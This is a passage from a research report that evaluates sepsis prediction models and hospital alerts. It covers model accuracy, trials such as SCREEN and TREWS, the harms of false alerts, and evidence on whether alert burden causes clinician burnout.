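For the prediction-level analysis, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated the AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

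Other teams found a much smaller gap. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 at the encounter level and 0.84 for individual scores with the same eight-hour horizon. At the four health systems, the AUROC range fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86 when the researchers tested predictions of sepsis onset within four hours.

The hour-by-hour method may explain some of the difference. It compares patients only with others at the same hour, which removes the advantage a model gains in pooled results by giving higher scores early in the stay, when sepsis is more likely. At Tufts, 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores were above the threshold in the first two hours, compared with no more than 2.9% later. The hourly results were also based on few cases later in the stay, and the Tufts model had no local training. The 0.62 is therefore a harsh estimate of how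 well version 2 ranks patients, although the low PPV is in line with the other studies.

Andrew Wong and colleagues used the same thresholds throughout, but the number of alerts per true case at the four health systems varied greatly with the time allowed for sepsis to appear.

| Sepsis begins | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
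| Within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| At any later time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The short horizons make the alert burden look heavier than it would be in practice. Every score above the threshold counts as an alert, so a patient whose score stays high for three hours adds about 12 alerts to the total. A sensible hospital would not page the doctor for each one.

The longest horizon has the opposite problem, because an alert on Monday counts as correct even if sepsis begins on Friday. Andrew Wong and colleagues suggest that the figure for this horizon is useful for decisions about the whole stay, such as whether to put a patient on a sepsis watchlist. Once the hospital has dealt with repeat alerts, the 12-hour figure is more relevant for an alert that sends a doctor to the bedside immediately.

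### Silencing the repeats

A hospital can avoid most repeat alerts by silencing alerts on a patient for several hours after one fires. Two teams simulated an eight-hour silence and got seemingly contradictory results.

Andrew Wong and colleagues found that silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts at all four health systems. PPV remained low, as expected, because silencing stops repeat alerts about a patient but doesn't make the original alert more likely to be right.

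Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms caused the drop. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an alert too soon, and the silenced period that follows can include the hours when a warning would be most useful.

Both results can be true, because one team counted alerts and the other measured how well the model's output separated patients. But the fall in AUROC to 0.53 probably exaggerates the harm. Tuttle and colleagues counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within eight hours, and the silence after an alert also lasted eight hours. Any patient who developed sepsis during a silence had therefore already had a correct alert.

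A correct alert can still come too early to help. If a patient sets off an alert at 1 p.m., the doctor may examine him, find nothing and move on. If his score then climbs steeply at 5 p.m., the software will not send another alert before 9 p.m., even though a second examination at 5 would reveal much more.

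## Do patients do better when sepsis alerts go straight to the treating team?

Sending sepsis alerts to a patient's own nurses, doctors or pharmacists often speeds up treatment a little. Whether this saves lives is much less certain, because most studies that report fewer deaths compared patients in ways that make it hard to attribute the difference to the alert.

Researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts, because a model's accuracy alone can't show whether patients do better. Even a mediocre model could help if a few of its alerts reach a doctor who has all the information but hasn't yet recognized sepsis.

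### Randomized tests in emergency departments

The best evidence in favor of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. A committee of specialists in quality, infectious disease, pharmacy, emergency medicine and informatics first ran the model in the background to check it, according to slides from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). Then, from August to December 2019, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned adults in the main emergency department to standard care with or without the alert (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022). The alert put a flag in the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist. The researchers silenced the alerts in the standard care group, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

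The 285 patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the 313 in standard care (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in standard care (p = 0.011). The two groups received antibiotics and intravenous fluids at similar rates, so the alert doesn't seem to have caused much extra treatment.

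The trial did not show that the alert prevented deaths. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that neither hospital mortality (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly. A measure that combines death with time in the hospital can reach significance when neither does alone. The trial was also small and limited to one hospital. It can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist, who may have helped more.

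Other randomized trials have found smaller effects or none. At a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients with sepsis who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. But the hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, and the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

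*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine learning alerts in four children's emergency departments, aiming to get more children treated before they went into shock. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that 39.0% of children received early treatment in one group and 38.9% in the other, with no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

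Better care doesn't necessarily lead to a measurable drop in deaths, either. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pages about patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis and who were at risk of missing a required treatment step. Complete care rose from 17.1% of patients without the pages to 22.7% with them, but mortality was nearly the same, at 8.3% without and 8.4% with. With fewer than 60 deaths in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

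### Why patients of prompt responders do better

Clinicians responded far better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning model from Johns Hopkins University, than they do to most alerts. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed it for two years at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. The alert went to the patient's doctor or another clinician who could prescribe. That clinician could open a page with the model's analysis and record whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians did this for 89% of the 31,591 flagged encounters, and within three hours for 73%.

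By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The commentary gives some of the credit for TREWS to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design it. At the hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians' feedback led the developers to hold back each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This change may have mattered a lot, because it presumably made the alerts more believable, though it would also have given staff somewhat less warning.

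In 2022 Adams and colleagues analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Patients with a prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

TREWS flagged all of these patients. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transforming sepsis management* that there was no comparison group without the system. The study compared patients whose clinicians quickly agreed with the alert to those whose clinicians disagreed, hesitated or didn't answer, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

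Suppose an alert has no effect. It flags 200 patients with sepsis, of whom 100 are clear cases with a 10% risk of death and 100 are confusing cases with other serious problems and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80 of the clear cases and 30 of the confusing ones.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 80 | 30 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 12.7% |
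| Not promptly confirmed | 20 | 70 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 17.8% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by five percentage points, even though it had no effect. This is confounding, because the clinician's response depends on something that also affects the patient's chance of survival.

Even among patients with sepsis who went on to need at least four days of antibiotics, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed more alerts when typical symptoms were missing and when the patient was severely ill overall. They also dismissed more in the evening and overnight, when Henry and colleagues suspect clinicians were busier. A prompt confirmation could therefore partly reflect an obvious case or a quiet shift. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, who are generally less likely to die, and this pattern would make TREWS look less effective.

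Adams and colleagues adjusted for the patients' symptoms and severity of illness, which should have removed some of the bias. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which may not show how sick the patient looked or how many other patients the doctor had.

The evidence on antibiotics has the same weakness. Henry and colleagues found that the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly than when the clinician dismissed it or didn't answer. This comparison is close to circular, because a doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will order antibiotics sooner than one who has recorded that the patient doesn't.

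A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone assigned to the alert, including patients whose alerts staff ignored, with everyone assigned to no alert. The MetroHealth result is less impressive than the TREWS result, but it is better evidence that an alert had an effect.

### Comparing before and after

A hospital that wants to use the alert for every patient can instead compare outcomes before and after it goes live. Differences in who responds to the alert don't bias this comparison, because it includes all the later patients, but other changes over the same period can look like effects of the alert.

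In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a neural network that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego when they open a patient's chart. The researchers chose nurses because nurses open charts more often than emergency doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. Nurses could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify the doctor immediately. They chose to notify the doctor for about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered, and their responses stayed consistent over the five months of the study.

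After COMPOSER launched, 9.5% of the 1,152 patients with sepsis died in the hospital. Boussina and colleagues used data from 5,065 earlier patients to predict that 11.4% would have died without it, accounting for the season, how busy the departments were and how ill the patients were. The difference implies that the alert saved 22 lives.

However, actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point benefit comes from a predicted rise in deaths that didn't happen. Mortality could have risen without the alert, since the alert ran mostly through the winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the observed fall from 10.3% to 9.5% could be due to chance (p is about 0.4 with these numbers of patients).

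The changes in treatment also look too small to explain 22 lives saved. On-time antibiotics reached 84.6% of patients, compared with a predicted 82.8%. Among 1,152 patients, that is at most 21 extra people, and the earlier treatment would have had to save nearly all of them. More patients in shock also received enough fluid, and some patients may have got antibiotics sooner without crossing the three-hour line, but the true effect on mortality was probably smaller than the estimate. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

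Boussina and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from nurses alerting doctors. Their evidence is that patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify the doctor than when the nurse gave no answer. But antibiotics also came about 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that treatment was already under way, and COMPOSER is very unlikely to have caused that difference. The nurses' answers probably reflect how obvious the case was, as the doctors' answers did at Johns Hopkins.

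*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint about Epic's model, reports an even larger effect. In the four months after clinicians at one health system could see the scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with a predicted 1.82%. If the scores caused that difference, they prevented about 87 deaths in 14,254 hospital stays, or a third of all predicted deaths, including those unrelated to sepsis. The rate of sepsis also fell. It seems more likely that the later patients were healthier in ways the prediction missed, or that a comparison with only four months, from late August to December, was misleading.

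### The SCREEN trial

By far the largest randomized trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), tested one of the simplest alerts. The trial included 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert, known as SCREEN after the trial, fired when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria (fast breathing, altered mental state and low blood pressure) within 12 hours. Under the trial protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it. They did so for a little over 70% of the patients with alerts, according to Critical Care Reviews.

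The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with the alert running silently. About every two months, the researchers made it visible in another five wards, in random order, until every ward had it. For most of the trial, the alert was visible in some wards and not in others, which allows a fair comparison within the same period.

The table shows the raw rates and the ratios adjusted for time period and ward. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the visible alert.

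| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert silent | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
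| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

Raw mortality was almost identical in the two groups, so the 15% reduction comes entirely from the adjustment. Adjusting may be reasonable, because patients with the visible alert in a stepped-wedge trial come mostly from the later months, which here fell during the pandemic. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of the patients with the visible alert and 5.2% of the others. If the later patients were sicker, equal mortality could be a real improvement.

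The answer depends on how well the adjustment worked. Correcting for each time period assumes that events such as a COVID-19 wave affected the wards in much the same way. But some wards became intensive care units and dropped out of the data for a while, and the patients they would have taken presumably went elsewhere.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths. Only 4,299 patients triggered a visible alert, so the alert would have had to save one in every 30 of them. Compared with the rates on silent wards, about 330 more of these patients had an order for intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 170 more had a lactate test. It would be surprising if those extra fluid orders and tests saved 143 lives. But more of these patients also got new antibiotics, and a nurse who goes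 to check for sepsis may notice another problem.

SCREEN's estimate is consistent with the earlier trials, which were too small to show whether alerts reduce deaths. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomized studies with 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, almost the same as SCREEN's ratio, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients in the alert groups got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average. Both differences could be due to chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend screening, but their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN was published.

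An older trial tested a machine learning system called InSight. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* report that 9.0% of patients died with it and 21.3% without it. The trial had only 142 patients, so those percentages represent about 22 deaths in total.

More trials are under way, but they may not show whether the alerts improve survival. A registry entry copied by Syfrah describes a trial of sepsis and deterioration scores that began in February 2026. The trial's primary outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after the score rises, and the researchers expect to finish collecting that data in December 2027.

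### What false alerts cost

Much of the harm from false alerts falls on patients without sepsis, and several of the favorable studies left them out. Adams and colleagues analyzed only patients who had sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine unneeded antibiotics or other harms among patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

The smallest drawback is the time clinicians spend evaluating alerts. Over two years, clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated 17,599 TREWS alerts for which they did not confirm sepsis, an average of about five a day at each hospital.

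Clinicians can also believe a false alert. They confirmed sepsis after 10,644 TREWS alerts, but only 5,388 of those patients met the criteria that the researchers applied afterward. Some of the rest may have received antibiotics they didn't need. Others may have had real infections that the criteria missed, or that early treatment stopped before they caused organ failure. The published counts don't separate these groups.

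SCREEN has the most worrying numbers on harm. Among patients who triggered an alert, 80.8% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when the alert was visible, compared with 72.2% when it was silent. Antibiotics can cause *C. difficile*, a sometimes fatal bowel infection, and the adjusted ratio implies about 43 extra cases among the patients with the visible alert. The same calculation gives about 216 extra patients who started kidney treatment.

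These harms are about as credible as the mortality benefit, because they come from the same wards and similar adjustments. Anyone who accepts that the alert prevented 143 deaths should also take the 216 seriously, and if the pandemic explains the kidney failure, it may also explain the lower mortality. More antibiotic use could plausibly explain the *C. difficile* result, but the overall number of days without antibiotics was almost the same in the two groups. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the increase in emergency calls may not reflect an actual rise in cardiac arrests.

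Other studies found no increase in treatment. At MetroHealth, for example, antibiotic use didn't rise. In both groups of the trial of pages about missing treatment steps, doctors stopped antibiotics early for about a third of patients, and about two-thirds of patients had no bacteria in any culture. Negative cultures don't rule out sepsis, but these figures suggest that doctors give antibiotics to many patients who they later decide didn't have sepsis. An alert that makes doctors suspect sepsis more often could increase that number.

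False alerts also make the next alert less useful. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins were less likely to evaluate a true TREWS alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but 22% more likely to if they had recently dealt with another TREWS alert. This fits overload better than desensitization, although the 22% difference may come from clinicians who like the system and answer every alert.

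### When a model with many false alarms can still help

Most of the alerts in these studies were false, but some of the systems probably helped patients. About a quarter of the encounters that TREWS flagged met the criteria for sepsis. In earlier testing, about one in five COMPOSER alerts was correct.

Sending alerts straight to the treating team works better when each clinician receives few of them and they take little effort to check. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, fewer than two for each nurse, so even a nurse who had only false alarms would rarely have been interrupted. A handful of doctors receiving the same 235 alerts would have been interrupted far more often. Some hospitals pay a dedicated reviewer to screen alerts before the treating team sees them.

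Alerts also need to come before treatment has begun. COMPOSER didn't send alerts for patients who had already been started on the standard set of sepsis treatments, and after a nurse responded to an alert, it sent no more for 8 to 12 hours. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model often flagged patients after their doctors had acted, which limits how much it could help at any hospital. MetroHealth's result suggests that it can still speed up treatment in an emergency department where the typical patient waits three hours for antibiotics. A hospital like the Thai one, where the typical wait was already 50 minutes, has much less to gain for the same number of false alarms.

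A hospital can tolerate far more false alarms if each one leads a nurse or pharmacist to review the case than if each one leads straight to broad-spectrum antibiotics.

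## Does alert burden cause burnout?

Frequent false alarms may wear a nurse down even if each takes only two minutes to check. Clinicians who feel overwhelmed by alerts report more burnout, but the evidence that alerts cause it is weak. When the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried to reduce notifications in its clinicians' inboxes, burnout fell no faster at the facilities with the largest reductions than at those where the number of notifications hardly changed.

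Much of the research on this question concerns inbox messages, such as test results, refill requests and reminders generated by algorithms, which wait in a list until the clinician opens them. Many papers call these messages "alerts", so readers can easily confuse them with the pop-ups that interrupt a drug order. A doctor can dismiss a pop-up in seconds, but an inbox message may bring ten minutes of work that she ends up doing at home. Other studies cover the audible alarms that nurses hear from bedside monitors. Findings about one type may not apply to the others.

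### How researchers measure burnout

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment that develops under chronic stress at work. The standard questionnaire, the 22-item Maslach Burnout Inventory, measures emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (becoming callous or detached toward patients) and a reduced sense of personal accomplishment. According to *Resilience and Burnout Among Physicians and the General US Working Population*, researchers usually count physicians as burned out if they score at least 27 out of 54 on exhaustion or at least 10 out of 30 on depersonalization, so a physician can meet the definition without a high exhaustion score.

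Many surveys use one or two questions instead. One common version asks people to choose among five statements, from "I enjoy my work. I have no symptoms of burnout" to one about feeling completely burned out and perhaps needing help. Anyone who picks the third statement or a worse one counts as burned out.

It isn't clear how accurately this single question detects burnout. *Burnout and intent to leave during COVID‐19* cites a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 87.4%, but *Prevalence of burnout and its determinants among Indonesian nurses* cites a later test with a sensitivity of only 53.8% and a specificity of 88.2%. If 40 of 100 nurses are burned out according to the full inventory, the question would identify 41 as burned out under the first figures and 29 under the second, including some false positives in both cases. Comparing burnout rates between studies that used different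 questionnaires is therefore risky.

### Inbox messages

Gregory, Russo and Singh (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout*, surveyed 16 primary care clinicians at a VA hospital in the southern United States. The clinicians estimated that they spent an average of more than two hours a day on inbox alerts, and they rated how burdensome the alerts felt. They also answered nine questions from the Shirom-Melamed burnout measure about physical fatigue, cognitive weariness and emotional exhaustion.

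Clinicians who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived burden scored, on average, 0.58 standard deviations higher on physical fatigue (p = 0.02) and 0.53 higher on cognitive weariness (p = 0.04). The link with emotional exhaustion was weaker (0.36), and chance could explain it. Hours spent on alerts did not significantly predict any of the three. The researchers analyzed both measures of workload together and otherwise adjusted only for how long each clinician had been at their workplace.

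Gregory and colleagues conclude that perceived burden predicts burnout but time spent on alerts does not. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 16 people. The coefficient for hours and physical fatigue was 0.29, which could be a real effect that the study was too small to detect. Gregory and colleagues also call the hours "objective" workload, although the clinicians estimated them. In group discussions, clinicians did complain about time, especially about having none set aside for alerts. Some wanted fewer alerts, while others wanted to keep every one for fear of missing something.

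In *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms* (2019), Tai-Seale and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, more than 900 physicians at the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a California medical group, and counted messages using six weeks of EHR data from 2016. The average physician received 243 messages a week, including 114 generated by the EHR, 53 from colleagues, and 30 from patients. Physicians who received more than the average number of system-generated messages had a 40% higher probability of burnout and a 38% higher probability of planning to cut their clinical hours.

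The unadjusted difference seems to have been somewhat larger. Fierce Healthcare's *Too many EHR-generated messages contributing to physician burnout* and HCPLive's *More Electronic Health Record Messages Linked to Physician Burnout* both report that 45% of burned-out physicians received more messages than average and 29% received an average number or fewer. These groups cover all burned-out physicians and should add up to 100%, so the outlets probably reversed the percentages. If instead 45% of physicians with above-average message volumes and 29% of the others were burned out, the overall rate would be 36%, which matches the study. Burnout would then have been about 55% more common in the high-volume group before adjustment. The analysis also included gender and physicians' views of their work environment, both of which were also linked to burnout.

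Baxter, Radha Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2022) did not find the same pattern in a later study, *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout*. They analyzed 1.45 million messages to 609 physicians and found no significant association between burnout and the number, length or tone of the messages. Tai-Seale was one of the researchers, so a rival group's skepticism doesn't explain the different result. The data came from 2020, when the pandemic may have obscured any effect of the inbox. Another possibility is that messages from software are more draining than messages in general.

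Physicians complain about automated messages. One interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* called the inbox "the bane of a primary care doctor's experience". But cutting messages is difficult. In another comment from the same study, a physician wanted to know immediately about some of a patient's emergency visits and appointments with other doctors, but didn't need to know about others. A hospital that switched off all these notices would lose the useful ones too.

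How valuable clinicians find alerts may also affect whether they stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR-based alerts can increase providers’ intention to quit, study finds* describes research in which those who saw little value in EHR alerts were more likely to be dissatisfied and to leave. However, clinicians who already dislike their jobs may think less of the alerts as a result.

### Pop-ups and alarms on hospital wards

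*Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* (Xia, Lew and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of what we would expect if pop-up alerts drove nurses to leave their jobs. The study followed 432 nurses at a large academic medical center in St. Louis during 2022, using EHR logs of nearly 14 million actions. It measured the share of each nurse's EHR activity that involved alerts, such as acknowledging an advisory or viewing a medication warning.

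During the year, 84 of the nurses (19%) left. The odds of leaving were about half as high for nurses at the 75th percentile for alert activity as for those at the 25th (odds ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.72). The researchers adjusted for age, sex, experience, service, shifts, number of patients and overall EHR activity. To avoid measuring how people behave once they have decided to quit, they ignored each departing nurse's last six weeks and used the six weeks before that.

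Xia and colleagues suggest that alerts may help nurses by reminding them of priorities. It is also possible that conscientious nurses who like their jobs respond to more alerts. The study measured how often nurses engaged with alerts, which is different from how many they received. The typical nurse engaged with only 1.5 per shift, so the study provides little evidence about wards where pop-ups are constant. The hospital's records didn't show why people left, and the researchers did not measure burnout.

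Medication work, by contrast, was associated with higher turnover. The odds of leaving were 2.2 times as high for nurses at the 75th percentile for the share of EHR activity spent giving drugs as for those at the 25th. This could be because the work itself is a strain or because patients who need more drugs are sicker.

Studies of audible alarms more often find a link with burnout, but they usually measure how tired of alarms nurses feel, not how many alarms they hear. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a fairly strong correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, which means that differences in one statistically account for about 30% of the differences in the other. But the correlation is based on few studies, and their results varied substantially.

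*Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* surveyed 219 intensive care nurses in two Iranian cities using the Maslach inventory and found weak correlations between alarm fatigue and burnout. More than half of the nurses reported no alarm fatigue, yet 96.3% reported a reduced sense of accomplishment, so alarms were probably not its main cause.

Alarm fatigue and burnout may correlate partly because their questionnaires overlap. Michels and colleagues include emotional strain in their definition of alarm fatigue, and emotional exhaustion is part of burnout. A nurse who feels drained could score high on both scales even if her unit has few alarms.

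### Other explanations for the link

Burnout could make alerts feel worse. An exhausted doctor may be overwhelmed by 50 messages that she would have handled easily a year earlier. The VA clinicians' answers fit this explanation, because their sense of burden was only weakly correlated with the hours they said they spent on alerts (r = 0.24, not statistically significant). But the correlation could also be weak because some alerts are much more draining per minute than others. Studies that count messages from system logs largely avoid the problem of burnout affecting clinicians' reports, since a physician's mood can't easily change how many reminders an algorithm sends.

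Log data can't rule out a common cause, though. A doctor with more patients, or sicker ones, gets more reminders and also has more of everything else to do. In the Palo Alto study, family physicians and internists received more than 2.5 times as many system-generated messages as surgeons, but primary care differs from surgery in many other ways that could affect burnout. Similarly, each nurse on an understaffed ward gets more alerts and has less time for breaks. Xia and colleagues did not find a clear association between turnover and the number of patient charts a nurse opened per shift, but that number is only a rough measure of how many patients the nurse had and doesn't account for how ill they were.

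Relationships at work may matter more for burnout than the EHR does. *Association of physician burnout with perceived EHR work stress* surveyed 627 physicians at an academic health center, half of whom reported burnout. Physicians who did not feel valued had 3.38 times the odds of burnout, and those whose values didn't match their clinic leaders' had 2.81 times the odds. Physicians who got more messages about renewing prescriptions had only 1.23 times the odds, and those with higher EHR stress had 1.15 times the odds.

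Those numbers exaggerate the contrast if the 1.15 applies to each one-point step on a stress scale, as seems likely. Someone five points higher would then have about twice the odds of burnout (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Still, the results agree with a survey of 1,752 family physicians described in ECRI's *Stressful Workplace versus the Electronic Health Record* (2017). In that survey, factors related to a stressful or hectic workplace had the strongest association with burnout.

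Documentation is another possible cause of burnout. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health records-related determinants of healthcare professionals' burnout and mitigation strategies*, reviewed 41 studies of 54,443 health care workers. They identified poor EHR design, time spent on documentation and administrative work as the main contributors. They also mention redundant alerts, but their table of the main EHR factors in each study lists responding to alerts for only one study, which had 116 participants. The table lists inbox messages several times, and using the EHR at home or outside working hours more often still.

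Yang and colleagues report that EHR use raises the odds of burnout about 2.5 times, but this figure is hard to interpret. Many of the studies in their review compared people who spent more time on the EHR, or disliked it more, with other EHR users. The results also varied enormously. Every study in the review's tables is listed as cross-sectional, meaning it measured EHR use and burnout at about the same time, so it can't show which came first.

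Palo Alto physicians who spent more time writing progress notes were not significantly more likely to be burned out, which also complicates the case against documentation. When the researchers asked about this, physicians said they had more autonomy over their notes and took satisfaction in writing good ones. Miliard, in *EHR messaging improvements could be key to reducing physician burnout*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that losing control of their schedules could leave physicians "feeling defeated". If so, an hour of work assigned by an algorithm could contribute more to burnout than an hour spent on work that physicians consider their own.

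### What happened when the VA cut notifications

The best test of whether alert burden causes burnout is to reduce the burden and see whether burnout falls. The VA came close to running that experiment in 2017, after a survey in which 87% of its primary care clinicians called their inbox notifications unmanageable. Each facility set a list of mandatory notifications and trained clinicians to switch off others they didn't need. *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (O'Connor, Helfrich and colleagues, 2023) compared staff surveys from 2016 and 2018 at 138 facilities, with 6,459 responses from primary care clinicians. Clinicians counted as burned out if, at least once a week, they felt burned out or worried that the job was hardening them emotionally.

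Average notifications fell from 128 to 114 per clinician per day, but the change differed greatly between facilities. Some had already cut their notifications and had to add new ones to comply. The researchers could therefore compare each facility with its own past, then compare the changes across facilities. The last column of the table shows how burnout changed relative to facilities where notifications stayed about the same, adjusted for respondents' age, gender and years at the VA.

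| Change in notifications | Facilities | Daily notifications, 2016 | Daily notifications, 2018 | Relative change in burnout, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 30% | 20 | 159 | 83 | +3.6 (−5.7 to 12.9) |
| Fell by 7% to 30% | 51 | 132 | 111 | +1.1 (−4.5 to 6.9) |
| Changed by less than 7% | 41 | 123 | 122 | Comparison group |
| Rose by 7% to 30% | 19 | 113 | 130 | −0.4 (−10.2 to 9.4) |
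| Rose by more than 30% | 7 | 83 | 142 | −7.2 (−16.8 to 2.4) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the estimates for the largest changes are in the opposite direction from what the VA might have hoped. Burnout fell across the system by about 6 percentage points after adjustment, apparently for reasons that had little to do with notifications. The seven facilities that started with the fewest notifications also had the most burnout at the start, at 61.3%, but seven facilities are too few to support a strong conclusion.

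The results don't rule out a modest benefit. For the facilities with the deepest cuts, the confidence interval includes a drop in burnout up to 5.7 points larger than the comparison group's. A typical facility had only about 25 respondents in the first survey, and the people who responded two years later weren't necessarily the same ones. Some of the most burned-out clinicians may have left their facility or ignored the survey.

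A more basic problem is that the VA may have removed the wrong messages. The initiative targeted duplicates and notifications that required reading but no action. O'Connor and colleagues point out that these may have taken little time. Clinicians may already have been ignoring some of them. Even after the deepest cuts, a clinician received 83 notifications a day, including the abnormal results and referrals that create real work. Cutting low-value messages might make important results easier to find without saving clinicians much time.

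*Assessing the Impact on Electronic Health Record Burden* also found little change in burnout at a Canadian mental health organization after five years of involving physicians in efforts to reduce EHR burden. About a quarter of respondents met the threshold for burnout in each survey. Of the 33 who met it in the later survey, 20 said that the EHR contributed often or always. But the study had no comparison group, and the pandemic came between the surveys, so burnout might have increased without the program.

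The VA study shows that a hospital shouldn't expect lower burnout from trimming inbox notifications alone. It did not test removing pop-up alerts, which interrupt clinicians more but usually take less time. A good test would remove pop-ups on randomly chosen wards and measure burnout, interruptions, and time spent in the EHR on all the wards before and afterward.

### Sepsis alerts

These results can't be applied directly to sepsis alerts, because Xia and colleagues could not separate types of alert and the inbox studies concern a different kind of work. A sepsis alert can send a nurse to the bedside and leave her worrying whether she was right to do nothing, so the number of alerts may be a poor measure of the strain they cause. The nurses who used COMPOSER probably got too few alerts for volume alone to burn them out, but the experience could be very different for a ward doctor who receives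 several a day or for someone whose whole job is to review them. To find out whether sepsis alerts contribute to burnout, researchers would need to measure the extra visits, tests and calls that follow each alert, and ask the staff who handle the alerts about burnout.

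## How can hospitals cut alerts without losing the important ones?

Hospitals can often remove thousands of alerts a week by switching off or repairing a few of the worst. Showing that no important alerts were lost is much harder, and most studies haven't tested this. The best evidence comes from Dutch intensive care units, where patients received fewer dangerous drug combinations when the software warned doctors only about the serious ones.

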